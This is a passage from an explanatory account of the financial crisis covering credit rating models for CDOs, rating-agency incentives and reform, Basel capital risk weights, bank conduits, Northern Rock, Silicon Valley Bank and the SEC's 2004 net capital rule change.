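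In the early CDOs this mattered less, because they mixed mortgages with credit card debt, aircraft leases and other loans. After losses on aircraft leases and mobile-home loans, the industry blamed the diversity and filled the CDOs with mortgages. Witt got approval to test the correlation assumptions against the securities backing a few CDOs, but a contract dispute stopped him from buying the software for the test.

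In June 2005 Moody's switched to the Gaussian copula, which other agencies and investment banks were already adopting. This method gives each bond a score,

*X* = √*ρ* × *M* + √(1 − *ρ*) × *Z*,

where *M* is a random number shared by all the bonds, representing something like the state of the housing market, and *Z* is a random number for each bond alone. Both follow a normal distribution. A bond with a 5% chance of default defaults when its score falls below −1.645, because 5% of a normal distribution lies below that point. Here *ρ* is the correlation between the scores, not between the defaults, so its values are not comparable with the earlier 14%. Monte Carlo simulation then shows how often many bonds default together.

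Moody's set the correlation *ρ* at 27% for two subprime bonds issued a year apart. After the crash, it replaced its assumptions with correlations two to three times as high. The next table shows how much such a change affects the chance that at least 80% of the bonds in a large pool of identical bonds default. More than 80% of the Baa mortgage tranches issued in 2006 failed to make promised payments.

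| Chance that one bond defaults | Correlation between scores | Chance that at least 80% default |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27% | about 1 in 370,000 |
| 5% | 54% | about 1 in 800 |
| 25% | 27% | about 1 in 270 |

Doubling the correlation turns an event that would practically never happen into one that a careful investor should worry about. Keeping the correlation the same but recognizing that the bonds were much riskier than BBB has an even larger effect, so it is hard to say which error did more damage. The copula formula, which accounts of the crisis often single out, could have given a sensible warning with worse bonds or a higher correlation as inputs. *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown* (Barnett-Hart, 2009), an undergraduate thesis using data on 735 CDOs, puts most of the blame on poor mortgages made in 2006 and 2007.

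Witt disputes that Moody's loosened its CDO model to win business. In his comparison for a CDO of BBB tranches with a 23% cushion, the new method was stricter, giving an expected loss of 0.0067% against 0.0037% under the old one. He did worry that the copula made extreme joint losses too rare, and that it might have lowered standards for CDOs of higher-rated bonds. By his account, standards for most CDOs held steady, but the underlying loans got worse and the models did not capture the decline.

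### Who relied on the grade

Few investors could do this work themselves. Jerome Fons, another former Moody's managing director, acknowledged that investors generally could not obtain loan-by-loan data and that many could not do the statistical analysis. Wing Chau, who chose the bonds for the CDOs he managed, said he too had relied on the agencies and that their consistent ratings had "lulled" him.

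Regulation added to the demand for high ratings. American regulators had referred to bond ratings since 1931, and in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using them to set capital requirements for securities firms. It feared that demand for high ratings would lead agencies to inflate them, so it accepted only ratings from agencies it officially recognised, at first Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Money market funds could buy only highly rated short-term debt, and from 1989 pension funds could buy asset-backed securities rated A or better. Bank capital rules also let banks hold less capital against AAA bonds than against lower-rated ones.

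The sale documents give the most direct evidence that ratings increased exposure. They typically allowed a CDO to be issued only if each tranche obtained a stated grade from a named agency, so the deal would not have gone ahead without those grades. It is less certain how many fewer mortgages lenders would have made. CDOs bought the BBB tranches of mortgage securities, which raised the price of those tranches and pushed out the traditional investors, some of whom had studied the loans. This made it easier for lenders to sell the next batch. *The CDO Machine* concludes that lenders would have sold fewer mortgages without this demand. That is a reasonable inference from how the market worked, although nobody observed the same market with stricter ratings.

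### What happened to the bonds

The Commission's staff tracked the bonds issued in 2006 until their report in June 2010. A bond is impaired if it has missed a promised payment of principal, however small.

| Moody's rating at issue | Downgraded | Impaired |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage-backed securities, Aaa | about 80% | just under 10% |
| Mortgage-backed securities, Baa | over 90% | over 80% |
| CDOs, Aaa | over 90% | over 80% |
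| CDOs, Baa | over 90% | over 90% |

Aaa mortgage securities paid far more reliably than Aaa CDOs, although both were downgraded en masse. Roughly nine in ten of the Aaa mortgage securities were still paying principal as promised after the worst fall in house prices since the 1930s, so the cushion beneath them had mostly worked. More than eight in ten of the Aaa CDOs had missed payments, much as the calculation with thin BBB tranches would suggest.

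Even the better record was poor by Moody's own standard. If the tenth of Aaa mortgage securities that became impaired had each lost only 1% of principal, the average loss across all Aaa mortgage securities would have been 0.1%, about 60 times the Aaa benchmark. A loss of that size would still have done little harm to an investor who could hold the bonds to maturity.

The CDO losses were far larger. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012), a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia paper, identified 727 CDOs of this kind, which had issued $641 billion of bonds between 1999 and 2007. It estimates that write-downs will eventually reach $420 billion, or 65% of the original value. Bankers also repackaged most of the lower-rated CDO tranches into other CDOs instead of selling them to investors, so one failing BBB tranche could cause losses in several layers of bonds.

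Moody's downgraded subprime mortgage securities well after the first warnings. In October 2006 Moody's Economy.com, a separate subsidiary of the same company, forecast that national house prices would probably fall in 2007 for the first time since the Great Depression. By the end of February 2007 an index that falls as the cost of insuring BBB mortgage bonds rises had dropped from 100 to 67. In April Moody's projected that 2006 subprime loans would lose 6 to 8%, but still expected few downgrades among bonds rated A or higher. It made its first large round of downgrades on July 10, 2007, and did not make large downgrades of the Baa tranches until October. After July 10 it rated another $51 billion of CDOs, 88% of them Aaa.

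### Who paid the agencies

Until about 1970, investors paid for ratings by subscribing to the agencies' manuals. The agencies then began charging bond issuers instead. *Credit Rating Agencies In the Crosshairs* (Mayer, 2010) reports one explanation, that photocopiers had made it too easy to read the manuals without paying. The issuer then chose the agency, could drop it during the work, and often paid only when the deal closed.

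Ratings can become inflated under this system without anyone being dishonest. Suppose two agencies make honest estimates, and one allows a AAA tranche of 76% while the other allows 70%. If the bank always picks the higher figure, published ratings will be too generous on average, even though neither agency is biased. Regulators call this rating shopping, and Witt believes no single agency can stop it. For example, Moody's tightened its standards for commercial property bonds at the start of the crisis, and he remembers its market share falling from 75% to 25%.

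Ratings shopping explains only part of what happened in the subprime market, because most mortgage securities had more than one rating. Moody's and S&P each rated over 90% of them by 2007, and a bank that wanted both ratings could not drop the stricter agency. The threat of losing business may still have influenced the agencies. Moody's share of CDO ratings fell from over 90% in 2003 to between 60% and 70% in 2004, and was back above 90% by the third quarter of 2005, just after it changed its correlation model. The timing suggests that Moody's may have changed the model to win back business, but Witt attributes the recovery to a correction by S&P. S&P had been slow to allow for rising interest rates, so it rated BBB mortgage tranches higher than Moody's did until it corrected this in mid-2005.

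Witt's testimony on working conditions is more damaging. In late 2004 or early 2005, a banker at Goldman Sachs asked him to keep Rick Michalek, an unusually thorough lawyer at Moody's, off the bank's CDOs for a year. Witt agreed because he feared that complaining to his superiors would cost Michalek his job. Deal volume was growing by 50% a year, investment banks kept hiring away his best analysts, and his boss once lost a strong candidate by refusing to pay an extra $20,000. In 2006 Moody's gave Aaa ratings to 9,029 mortgage securities, more than 30 every working day, according to remarks from the Commission's hearing reproduced in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. At that rate, analysts had little time to question a model, and banks that knew the published rules could build their CDOs to satisfy them.

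The conflict of interest cannot be the whole explanation. The banks that arranged CDOs kept large amounts of the top tranches and lost heavily on them. They would hardly have kept them if they had known the ratings were false. Witt attributes the failure mainly to the almost universal assumption that house prices would not fall nationwide. Paying the agencies differently would have reduced the pressure to give generous ratings, but it would not have given them data on a nationwide fall in house prices, which had not happened since the 1930s.

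### The agencies' reply

The agencies have long maintained that a rating is an opinion, even as regulators required investors to use their ratings. S&P ended its reports by warning readers not to rely on its ratings in making any investment decision. American courts largely accepted this position, sometimes treating ratings as protected speech, and in 1999 one court ruled that an investor's reliance on them was "not reasonable".

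A narrower version of the defence is that ratings concern only default, not a bond's price or how easily its owner can sell it. Witt says he held this view at the time and insisted that a CDO could issue highly rated short-term debt only if a bank had promised to buy it when nobody else would. Mary Schapiro, then head of the SEC, conceded in 2010 that many regulators, including her own agency, had wrongly assumed AAA bonds would remain easy to sell.

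This defence is fair for AAA mortgage securities, since most of them kept paying. But a nearly correct rating could still lead to disaster, because a highly leveraged bank can fail if it has to sell its bonds after a small fall in price, even if they would have paid in full ten years later. The mistake in that case was treating a low chance of default as permission to borrow heavily. The defence does not help with CDOs, where the bonds themselves defaulted.

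Witt also points out that investors seemed to agree with the ratings. The extra interest they demanded on Aaa CDO bonds fell from above 0.6 percentage points in 2003 to below 0.3 by June 2005. But this is little independent evidence that the ratings were right, because many investors had used them as their starting point.

### What reform changed

Before the crash, Congress had already passed the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006, which took effect in June 2007. The law set out how an agency could gain official recognition and required it to disclose its methods and track record, but barred the SEC from regulating the substance of the ratings. Witt thinks the law probably made rating shopping worse, because it encouraged more agencies to compete for issuers' business.

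The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American reform after the crisis, went further by creating an Office of Credit Ratings at the SEC to inspect the agencies every year, with power to fine them or withdraw their recognition if they produced too many wrong ratings. The Act also allowed investors to sue over ratings that an agency had given recklessly. This weakened the defence that a rating is only an opinion, although the effect depended on how judges would apply the provision.

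Congress was more cautious about changing who pays for ratings, and issuers still pay for most of them. Senator Al Franken proposed that issuers pay into a government-run pool, whose officers would choose the agency at random, so that issuers could no longer pick a generous one. The final act only required the SEC to study the matter and then devise a way to stop issuers from choosing the agency they expected to give the highest rating. Other proposals included withholding the fee for two or three years to see how the bond performed. Henry Kaufman, a former Wall Street economist, wanted investors to pay again, as they had before 1970. Any such system would have to deal with the problem that ended the old one, since investors have little reason to buy a rating they can see for free.

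## Risk weights and Northern Rock's approved capital model

Banks had a reason to buy AAA bonds even if they doubted the rating, because the capital rules favored those bonds. The Basel Committee's 1988 accord, now known as Basel I, required a bank to have capital worth 8% of its risk-weighted assets. Its few risk weights included 0% for the debt of rich countries' governments, 20% for claims on banks, 50% for home mortgages and 100% for ordinary company loans. A loan to a strong company therefore needed as much capital as a loan to a weak one, although the weak company paid more interest.

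In 2001 American regulators tried to make the weights for securitised assets more precise by tying them to credit ratings.

| Rating | Risk weight | Capital needed for $100 | Leverage the rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA or AA | 20% | $1.60 | 62.5 |
| A | 50% | $4 | 25 |
| BBB | 100% | $8 | 12.5 |
| BB | 200% | $16 | 6.25 |

A bank with $100 of mortgages at the 50% risk weight needed $4 of capital, which allowed leverage of 25. If it exchanged the mortgages for $100 of AAA securities backed by similar mortgages, it needed only $1.60, which allowed leverage of 62.5. A 1.6% fall in the value of the securities would then wipe out that capital.

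Some of this reduction was fair, since the owner of an AAA tranche has passed the first losses to someone else. But the AAA tranche of a CDO got the same 20% weight, although it was far more fragile than an ordinary AAA mortgage bond. Banks also gained by repackaging lower-rated securities, because BBB securities needed five times as much capital as AAA and BB securities ten times as much. In the CDO from the Commission staff's example, $100 of BBB tranches, which needed $8 of capital, became $76 of AAA bonds, which needed $1.22, plus smaller tranches for other investors. Banks could also lower the weight by buying default protection, and selling it became a large business for AIG.

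### Conduits and who bore their losses

Banks needed even less capital for assets they kept in a conduit. This was a legal entity that bought long-term assets with money raised by selling asset-backed commercial paper, debt that usually fell due within a month. Most of the assets were rated AAA or judged to be of similar quality. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) found that the amount of this paper doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. The buyers were mainly money market funds, and the paper got the high rating they needed partly because a bank promised to repay it if the conduit could not sell new paper.

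American regulators required full capital for a bank's promise to cover defaults on assets, as if the bank owned them. For a promise to cover only a shortage of cash, they required no capital at first, and a tenth of the normal amount from 2004. Banks therefore wrote promises that counted as the second type but worked like the first. The bank had to pay unless the conduit's assets were in default, and the contract typically defined default as a downgrade below investment grade. Half of the outstanding commercial paper had 28 days or less to run, and AAA bonds rarely fall that far in a month, so investors could get their money back before the exception applied. Under the 2004 rule, a bank needed 16 cents of capital for $100 of AAA securities in such a conduit.

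There is fairly strong evidence that the capital rule encouraged this business. Growth stalled in 2001, when regulators considered stricter treatment after the collapse of Enron, which had hidden debts in similar entities. Growth resumed after American regulators confirmed the lighter treatment in July 2004. Spain and Portugal did not allow the exemption, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Among large banks, those with less equity relative to total assets issued more of the paper that brought capital relief, but not more of other conduit paper. A bank that was simply more aggressive would probably have issued more of both.

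Risk-weighted ratios barely reflected the exposure. The table shows five of the largest sponsors in January 2007. The Tier 1 ratio is Tier 1 capital, the highest-quality regulatory capital, divided by risk-weighted assets.

| Bank | Conduit paper | Tier 1 capital | Paper as a share of Tier 1 capital | Tier 1 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | $92.7 billion | $90.9 billion | 102% | 8.6% |
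| ABN Amro | $68.6 billion | $31.2 billion | 220% | 8.5% |
| Bank of America | $45.7 billion | $91.1 billion | 50% | 8.6% |
| Deutsche Bank | $38.7 billion | $31.0 billion | 125% | 8.5% |
| Société Générale | $38.6 billion | $29.4 billion | 131% | 7.8% |

On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities because it could no longer value them. Within a day, the extra interest that conduits paid on overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. By December, investors had cut their holdings of conduit paper to $833 billion. Investors lost very little, since only 2.5% of the paper defaulted by the end of 2008, and the conduits or their banks repaid in full everyone whose paper came with a promise to cover cash shortages. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, assuming the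 assets lost 5 to 15% of their value.

If the banks had known the assets were bad, they would have had good reason to sell them without a promise to repay. That they kept the risk suggests they believed the ratings, and the capital rule let them hold it with almost no equity. The paper stresses a less innocent motive. A bank's owners do not bear all the costs of a crisis, so they prefer more leverage than is good for everyone else. The banks may have had both motives, since a banker who thinks an asset is safe will also see little point in paying for capital against it.

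### How a bank's own model sets the weight

Basel II let banks with supervisory approval replace the fixed risk weights with weights based on their own estimates. Under this internal ratings-based approach, a bank estimates how likely each group of borrowers is to default within a year. Under the advanced version, it also estimates how much it would lose on each default. A formula set by the Basel Committee converts the estimates into a risk weight.

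The formula is a version of the Gaussian copula that Moody's used for CDOs, with borrowers in place of bonds. For mortgages the Committee fixed the correlation between scores at 15% and assumed that the factor shared by all borrowers is at its worst level in 1,000 years. If *p* is the normal chance of default, the share of borrowers who default in such a year is

*N*( (*G*(*p*) + √0.15 × 3.09) / √0.85 ),

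where *N* is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and *G* is its inverse. When *p* is 1%, about 11% of borrowers default. If the bank loses 45% of each defaulted loan, it loses 5% of the money lent. Subtracting the 0.45% it expects to lose in an average year leaves 4.5%, which it must cover with capital. Dividing by 8% converts this into a risk weight of 56.4%, the figure in a table by the Dallas Fed (2009), one of the regional banks of the Federal Reserve.

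| Estimated chance of default | Risk weight | Capital needed for $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 21.3% | $1.70 |
| 0.5% | 35.1% | $2.81 |
| 1% | 56.4% | $4.51 |
| 5% | 148.2% | $11.86 |

Lowering the estimated chance of default from 1% to 0.25% reduces the required capital by more than 60%. The difference in defaults is three borrowers in 400, which is hard to establish from a few years of data when house prices rose and almost nobody defaulted. Halving the estimated loss on each default halves the weight. So a formula designed for a one-in-1,000-year loss depends on two numbers that the bank usually estimates from recent, ordinary years. When conditions worsen, the estimates rise, which raises the capital requirement just when the bank is least able to meet it. For this reason the FSA recommended in 2009 that banks use default rates averaged over good and bad years.

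### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a mid-sized mortgage bank based in Newcastle. In 2005 it became the largest net mortgage lender in Britain, and it aimed to grow by 20 to 25% a year. In a June 2006 note, the Canadian rating agency DBRS (2006) called the bank's leverage substantial, with assets close to 50 times equity, but found it "more conservative" on a risk-adjusted basis, with a Tier 1 ratio of 7.7%.

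The two figures imply an average risk weight of about 25%, if equity and Tier 1 capital were of similar size. Basel I gave mortgages a weight of 50%, but Northern Rock had packaged many of its mortgages into securities, which provided 40% of its funding and reduced the capital it needed. DBRS expected Basel II to reduce the capital requirement further. DBRS warned that a fall in house prices could hurt the bank and noted the bank's reliance on wholesale markets, but confirmed its high rating of the bank's short-term debt.

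Northern Rock had relied for years on short-term borrowing to grow. In 2006 retail deposits funded only about 12% of its growth, and its capital and reserves fell. More than two-thirds of the funding came from issuing mortgage-backed securities and covered bonds, which are bonds that a bank repays itself but backs with a pool of mortgages.

Northern Rock expected to be a major beneficiary of Basel II and preferred to pay out the excess capital through higher dividends, according to a trading statement reported in MPA's *Northern Rock reveals strong Q1 trading*. The FSA approved its capital model in mid-2007, and the economists Blundell-Wignall and Atkinson argue that the regulator knew this would sharply reduce the bank's capital. Adam Applegarth, the chief executive, said the approval meant that "the next stage of our strategic development can start", according to MPA's *Rising rates blamed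 for profit warnings*. The Irish Times' *Northern Rock ups dividend 30%* (2007) reported that the bank then announced a 30% higher dividend and a planned share buy-back in its half-year results. Applegarth also said that the bank was still lending aggressively.

The markets that bought Northern Rock's debt froze in August. At 8.30 pm on September 13 the BBC reported that the bank had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The Bank of England announced the loan at 7 am the next day, and long queues formed outside Northern Rock's branches. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report*, *The run on the Rock* (2008), calls this the first British bank run since Victorian times. The run stopped only after the government guaranteed the deposits. In *Reflections on Northern Rock*, Shin (2009) points out that the depositors ran after the central bank had offered support, whereas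 in the usual story a run forces the central bank to step in. He traces the trouble to high leverage combined with short-term borrowing from institutions, and does not regard securitisation as an immediate cause.

### What the approval contributed

Northern Rock failed because it ran out of funding. The Treasury Committee blamed its directors for a "reckless business model" that relied too heavily on wholesale markets. In a passage quoted by the blog Labour and Capital (2008), the Committee also criticised them for failing to insure against a loss of funding or arrange a standby loan.

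The approval came too late to have caused the bank's rapid growth or its leverage, which DBRS had reported a year earlier. The capital it released was also small compared with the funding problem. At the end of 2006, wholesale borrowing other than the securities and covered bonds made up about 24% of the bank's funding. The bank had about £2 of equity for every £100 of funding, so even doubling its equity would have replaced only £2 of the £24 that lenders could refuse to renew.

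This arithmetic understates what extra capital can do, because lenders consider a bank's capital when deciding whether to renew. A bank with assets at 25 times its equity might have kept some lenders that a bank at 50 times lost. Nobody can say how many, because by late August investors were avoiding British mortgage lenders in general. The expected approval may also have had an effect before it arrived, because management had long planned to return the released capital to shareholders and so had less reason to build up a reserve. Property Week, citing The Times, adds that the bank had breached capital rules about six months before its collapse, despite reporting a capital ratio of 9.74% at the end of March 2007. If that is right, the approval eased the requirements on a bank that was already struggling to meet them.

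The model was not obviously wrong. It estimated how much the bank would lose if borrowers defaulted, and the bank did not fail because of defaults. The FSA's approval therefore gave accurate or nearly accurate reassurance about default losses while the bank was exposed to a different risk, in its funding. It is harder to establish whether the approval made anyone overlook the funding risk. An opinion article in Emirates 24/7 in February 2008 argued that the FSA had concentrated on Basel II and neglected the weakness in the bank's funding. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*, which summarises the regulator's internal audit, reports that the division supervising Northern Rock had been busy with Basel II, but also with several large takeovers. None of the three department heads responsible for the bank met its senior managers in the period under review.

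Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, accepted that the supervision had fallen below an acceptable standard. *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse* (Langton, 2008) reports that he also said it was "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome. Northern Rock is thus a weak example of a certificate causing a bank to take more risk, but a better example of one making existing risk easier to tolerate. The dividend is the clearest sign that the bank intended to act on the approval.

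### Evidence on internal credit models

Northern Rock's model was in use for too short a time to show how banks behave under such a system, but Basel II has since given researchers much more data. Mariathasan and colleagues review several studies of credit risk models and conclude that the studies support theorists' prediction that banks use the models to understate risk and ease their capital constraints. They cite, among others, Behn, Haselmann and Vig's work on German banks.

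In a test also described in the review, Plosser and Santos compared banks' risk estimates with the interest they charged. A lender should charge more when it thinks a borrower is risky, so honest risk estimates should help to predict loan prices. For highly leveraged banks, the estimates that lowered their capital requirements did little to predict prices. This suggests that the banks knew more about the risk than they reported. Niepmann and Stebunovs found a similar pattern in Europe, where banks changed their models between the 2014 and 2016 stress tests in ways that reduced their projected loan losses.

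A model can produce lower figures for good reasons, such as better data or a bank's safer loans. The price test is the most persuasive evidence because it uses the bank's own judgment as the benchmark. Still, most of this research covers the years after Basel II came into use, so it cannot show that internal credit models inflated the boom. In most countries, the fixed weights and the ratings inflated it until the crisis began.

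### Leverage ratios and floors

The most direct remedy is a limit that ignores risk estimates. In 2009 the FSA proposed a maximum gross leverage ratio as a backstop to the risk-weighted rules. Morris and Shin (2008) had already argued for one on different grounds in *Financial Regulation in a System Context*. Bear Stearns had suffered a run despite meeting its capital requirements, and they thought that risk weights measure an asset's danger to its owner but not its importance to the system. They also proposed liquidity requirements, which would have addressed Northern Rock's problem more directly.

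Basel III, the Committee's post-crisis accord, requires a bank to hold Tier 1 capital of at least 3% of its total exposures, which allows leverage of about 33, and enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Northern Rock, whose assets were close to 50 times its equity, would probably have failed to meet the capital requirement.

A leverage ratio requires as much capital for a government bond as for a risky loan. A bank limited mainly by this ratio can raise its profits by replacing the bond with the loan, so regulators use the ratio alongside risk weights. The ratio also depends on counting all of a bank's assets. American banks faced a leverage test before the crisis, but it did not cover assets in conduits that they did not consolidate in their accounts.

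The Committee's other remedy, agreed in 2017, sets a floor for a bank's risk-weighted assets at 72.5% of the figure under the standard weights. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of mortgages with a standard weight of 50%, and its own model gives 21.3%. The bank would need $1.7 billion of capital under its model and $2.9 billion under the floor. It keeps some benefit from modelling, but it gains nothing by lowering its estimates further.

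Regulators have been slow to apply the floor. The European Union began at 50% in 2025 and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030, and Britain has scheduled its version to start in January 2027. American regulators proposed in 2023 to stop large banks from using internal models for credit risk, but after strong opposition from banks, the regulators announced in 2024 that they would rewrite the proposal. In late 2025 they relaxed the additional leverage requirement for the largest banks, partly because it discouraged those banks from holding government bonds.

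Some critics think regulators have focused too much on capital. In *The Turner Review on the Global Banking Crisis*, a response published by a British research forum, Ashby argues that losses can quickly exceed any required amount of capital and that capital rules do little to make managers prevent losses. He would put more effort into incentives and risk management. Northern Rock partly supports his view, since its directors could have arranged a standby loan under any capital rule. But regulators cannot easily measure the quality of management, and the banks with the least equity had the least room for mistakes, however good their managers were.

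### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023 with a large portfolio of US Treasury bonds and mortgage bonds backed by government agencies. These bonds have risk weights of 0% or 20%, which was a sound judgment about default because the government, or an agency it supports, will almost certainly repay them. The bank bought many of the bonds when interest rates were very low, and their prices dropped when the Federal Reserve raised rates in 2022.

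A ten-year bond bought for $100 that pays 1.5% a year falls in price to about $80 if similar new bonds start to pay 4%, even though the borrower is as likely to repay as before. A bank with half of its assets in such bonds would lose 10% of its total assets if it had to sell them at that price. This would wipe out its equity if its assets were ten times its equity. If the bonds had a risk weight of zero, the bank would have needed no capital for them under the credit rules.

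Silicon Valley Bank could leave most of this loss out of its regulatory capital as long as it did not sell the bonds. On March 8 it announced that it had sold some of them at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise new equity. Most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full. Customers tried to withdraw them at once, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

The leverage ratio would not have stopped this, because the bank's accounts valued the bonds at their purchase price, which made its equity look adequate. The low weights don't clearly explain why it bought so many bonds either, since its deposits had roughly tripled in two years and it had to invest the money somewhere. But business loans would have needed far more capital than Treasury bonds, and the capital rules did not take the bonds' maturity into account. A three-month Treasury bill, which would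 barely have lost value, also had a weight of zero.

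## The SEC's 2004 net capital rule change and investment bank leverage

The Basel rules covered commercial banks, while the SEC regulated America's five big investment banks (Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley). It set capital requirements for their broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that trade securities for customers and on the firm's own account. In April 2004 the SEC voted to let these subsidiaries calculate their capital using their own risk models instead of a fixed schedule of deductions. By the end of September 2008, Bear Stearns and Lehman were gone, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a takeover, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies. Many people blamed the 2004 vote for the leverage that had made all five fragile.

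### How the net capital rule worked

The SEC wanted a failing broker-dealer to have enough easily sold assets to repay its customers and creditors and to pay for its closure. The SEC's net capital rule therefore required each firm to calculate how much capital it had and how much it needed.

To calculate its net capital, a firm started with its equity and added certain loans that ranked behind its other debts. It subtracted anything it could not quickly turn into cash, such as buildings and unsecured claims. It then subtracted a haircut, a set percentage of the value of each security it owned, to allow for a fall in price before it could sell. Lee Pickard, a former SEC official who helped to design the rule, gives examples in American Banker's *SEC Exemption That Fanned Crisis Remains on the Books*. The haircut was 4.5% on a ten-year US government bond and 7% on other debt due in five to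 ten years. It was 100% on a security with no ready market, so none of that security's value counted toward net capital.

For the second calculation, a firm could choose between two tests. Under the first, its debts could not exceed 15 times its net capital, and regulators got an early warning at 12 times. Under the second, its net capital had to be at least 2% of roughly what its customers owed it, or $250,000 if that was more. Most broker-dealers with customer accounts chose the 2% test, according to *Financial Markets Regulation* (2009), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report.

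The 2% test did not cover the firm's own trading positions, so only the haircuts limited them. At a 7% haircut, $1 of capital supports about $14 of bonds, compared with about $22 at 4.5% and only $1 at 100%. Total leverage could be much higher, because broker-dealers also borrow to lend. If a firm borrows $10 billion against government bonds and lends the money to a hedge fund against similar bonds, its assets grow by $10 billion while its haircuts hardly change.

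### The bargain of 2004

In 2002 the European Union adopted a directive on the supervision of financial groups. All five investment banks had operations in London, and no American agency supervised their parent companies, so they could either submit to European supervision or find an American supervisor that the EU would accept as equivalent. RealClearMarkets' *The SEC Killed Wall Street On April 28, 2004*, published in February 2009, describes the resulting bargain, in which the SEC gained oversight of the parent companies and the firms gained a more flexible way of calculating capital.

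The SEC called the arrangement the Consolidated Supervised Entity programme. A broker-dealer that joined could replace the fixed haircuts with deductions from its own models of market and credit risk, including value-at-risk. In return, its parent company had to:

- accept SEC supervision of the whole group;
- calculate a capital ratio in line with Basel II, and notify the SEC if the ratio fell below 10% or was likely to;
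- keep a pool of cash and easily sold securities, sized by its own stress tests.

The broker-dealer itself needed net capital of at least $500 million. It also had to warn the SEC if its capital before haircuts fell below $5 billion, which SEC staff treated as the effective minimum.

On April 28, 2004, the commissioners discussed the proposals for 55 minutes. They asked whether the agency had the resources to supervise such large groups, and staff assured them that it did. The commissioners voted unanimously in favour.

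The SEC openly expected the models to reduce deductions by about 40% on average. James Kwak, a co-author of *13 Bankers*, quotes the agency's estimate in his 2012 blog post *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?* The table applies that estimate to an invented broker-dealer. It owns $40 billion of ten-year government bonds, $30 billion of corporate bonds and $1.1 billion of securities with no ready market, and its customers owe it $50 billion.

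| $ billion | Fixed haircuts | Own models |
|---|---|---|
| Equity plus eligible loans | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Buildings and unsecured claims | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Deductions for securities | −5.0 | −3.0 |
| Net capital | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Requirement (2% test) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Excess | 5.0 | 7.0 |

The firm's positions and its requirement are the same in both columns, but its measured capital is $2 billion higher under the models. It could use the extra $2 billion to hold more securities or try to move it to another part of the group.

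GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2004), a review of the new rule, reports that the SEC also estimated the value of this freedom. The agency expected firms to earn 0.2 percentage points more on the capital they released, or $26 million in total, which implies that it expected the rule to release about $13 billion. If the firms had moved all of that capital into businesses leveraged 25 to 1, it would have supported about $325 billion of assets. This is an upper limit, because the firms may not have used every dollar and might have raised some of the money anyway.

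### Did the SEC lift a cap?

The account that became popular in 2008 attributed a far larger effect to the rule change. Pickard argued that before the change a broker-dealer could borrow only about 12 times its net capital. He believed that Bear Stearns and its rivals could not have taken on so much debt under the old rule without substantially more capital. The New York Times and other outlets repeated the claim and presented it alongside the rise in the investment banks' leverage. RealClearMarkets said that leverage had generally stayed around 12, under a ceiling of 15, until the 2004 revision removed the limit. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Alan Blinder also blamed the SEC's decision.

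Erik Sirri, who directed the SEC's trading and markets division, replied in a speech in April 2009 that "the Commission did not undo any leverage restrictions in 2004". He explained that the 12 to 1 ratio was part of calculating how much capital a firm needed, which the SEC had not changed. The amendments mainly changed how a firm calculated the capital it had. Andrew Lo, a finance professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, repeated the correction in a 2012 review of 21 books on the crisis. He used the story as an example of experts passing on a mistake because it came from a reputable source.

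Naked Capitalism's *Debunking the Myth That an SEC Capital Rule Change Helped Cause the Crisis* quotes at length a Reuters article by the journalist Bethany McLean. She found that the broker-dealers of the five big firms had not used the 15 to 1 test since 1975, because they had chosen the alternative test. The 15 to 1 test also left out large parts of a firm's debt, so it did not measure what critics thought it did. McLean wrote that even the parent companies might have come in under 15 to 1 by the SEC's method of counting. A fair comparison between the old ratio and the crisis figure of 30 to 1 would need to count the same debts in both.

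The limit also applied only to subsidiaries. GAO confirmed that neither the parent companies nor their broker-dealers had faced an explicit limit on total leverage before or after 2004. The parents' history supports this, based on GAO's leverage figures for four of the five firms in 1998, when the old haircuts were in force, and the two years after.

| Firm | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
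| Goldman Sachs | 34.5 | 24.7 | 17.5 |
| Merrill Lynch | 30.9 | 23.8 | 22.2 |
| Lehman Brothers | 28.4 | 30.6 | 28.9 |
| Morgan Stanley | 22.5 | 21.6 | 22.1 |

A limit of 12 or 15 to 1 could not have been holding these companies back. Goldman's leverage ratio halved in two years while the rule stayed the same, so other factors clearly had a large effect on leverage. Goldman, Merrill and Lehman also had higher leverage in 1998 than at the end of 2006, by which time all five firms had joined the programme.

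Brown (2010), a GAO director, told Congress in testimony also titled *Financial Markets Regulation* that the five firms' combined leverage ratio rose from about 22 to 1 in 2002 to about 30 to 1 in 2007. The 40 to 1 that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission cited comes from a different measure. Goldman and Merrill started using the new calculation only in 2005, and Bear Stearns, Lehman and Morgan Stanley only in 2006. The 2004 vote therefore cannot explain growth in 2003. The combined figures also do not show whether each firm's borrowing sped up after it joined, which would be much better evidence of the rule's effect than the overall rise.

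### The case against the new haircuts

Kwak accepts that the ratio in the rule stayed the same, but thinks Sirri's statement is true only in a very narrow sense, because a limit on debt relative to net capital becomes looser if a firm may report more net capital for the same portfolio. He also points out that 1998 is an awkward benchmark for safety, because the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management caused a financial crisis that year. If investment banks' leverage had returned to its 1998 level by 2007, it was still dangerous.

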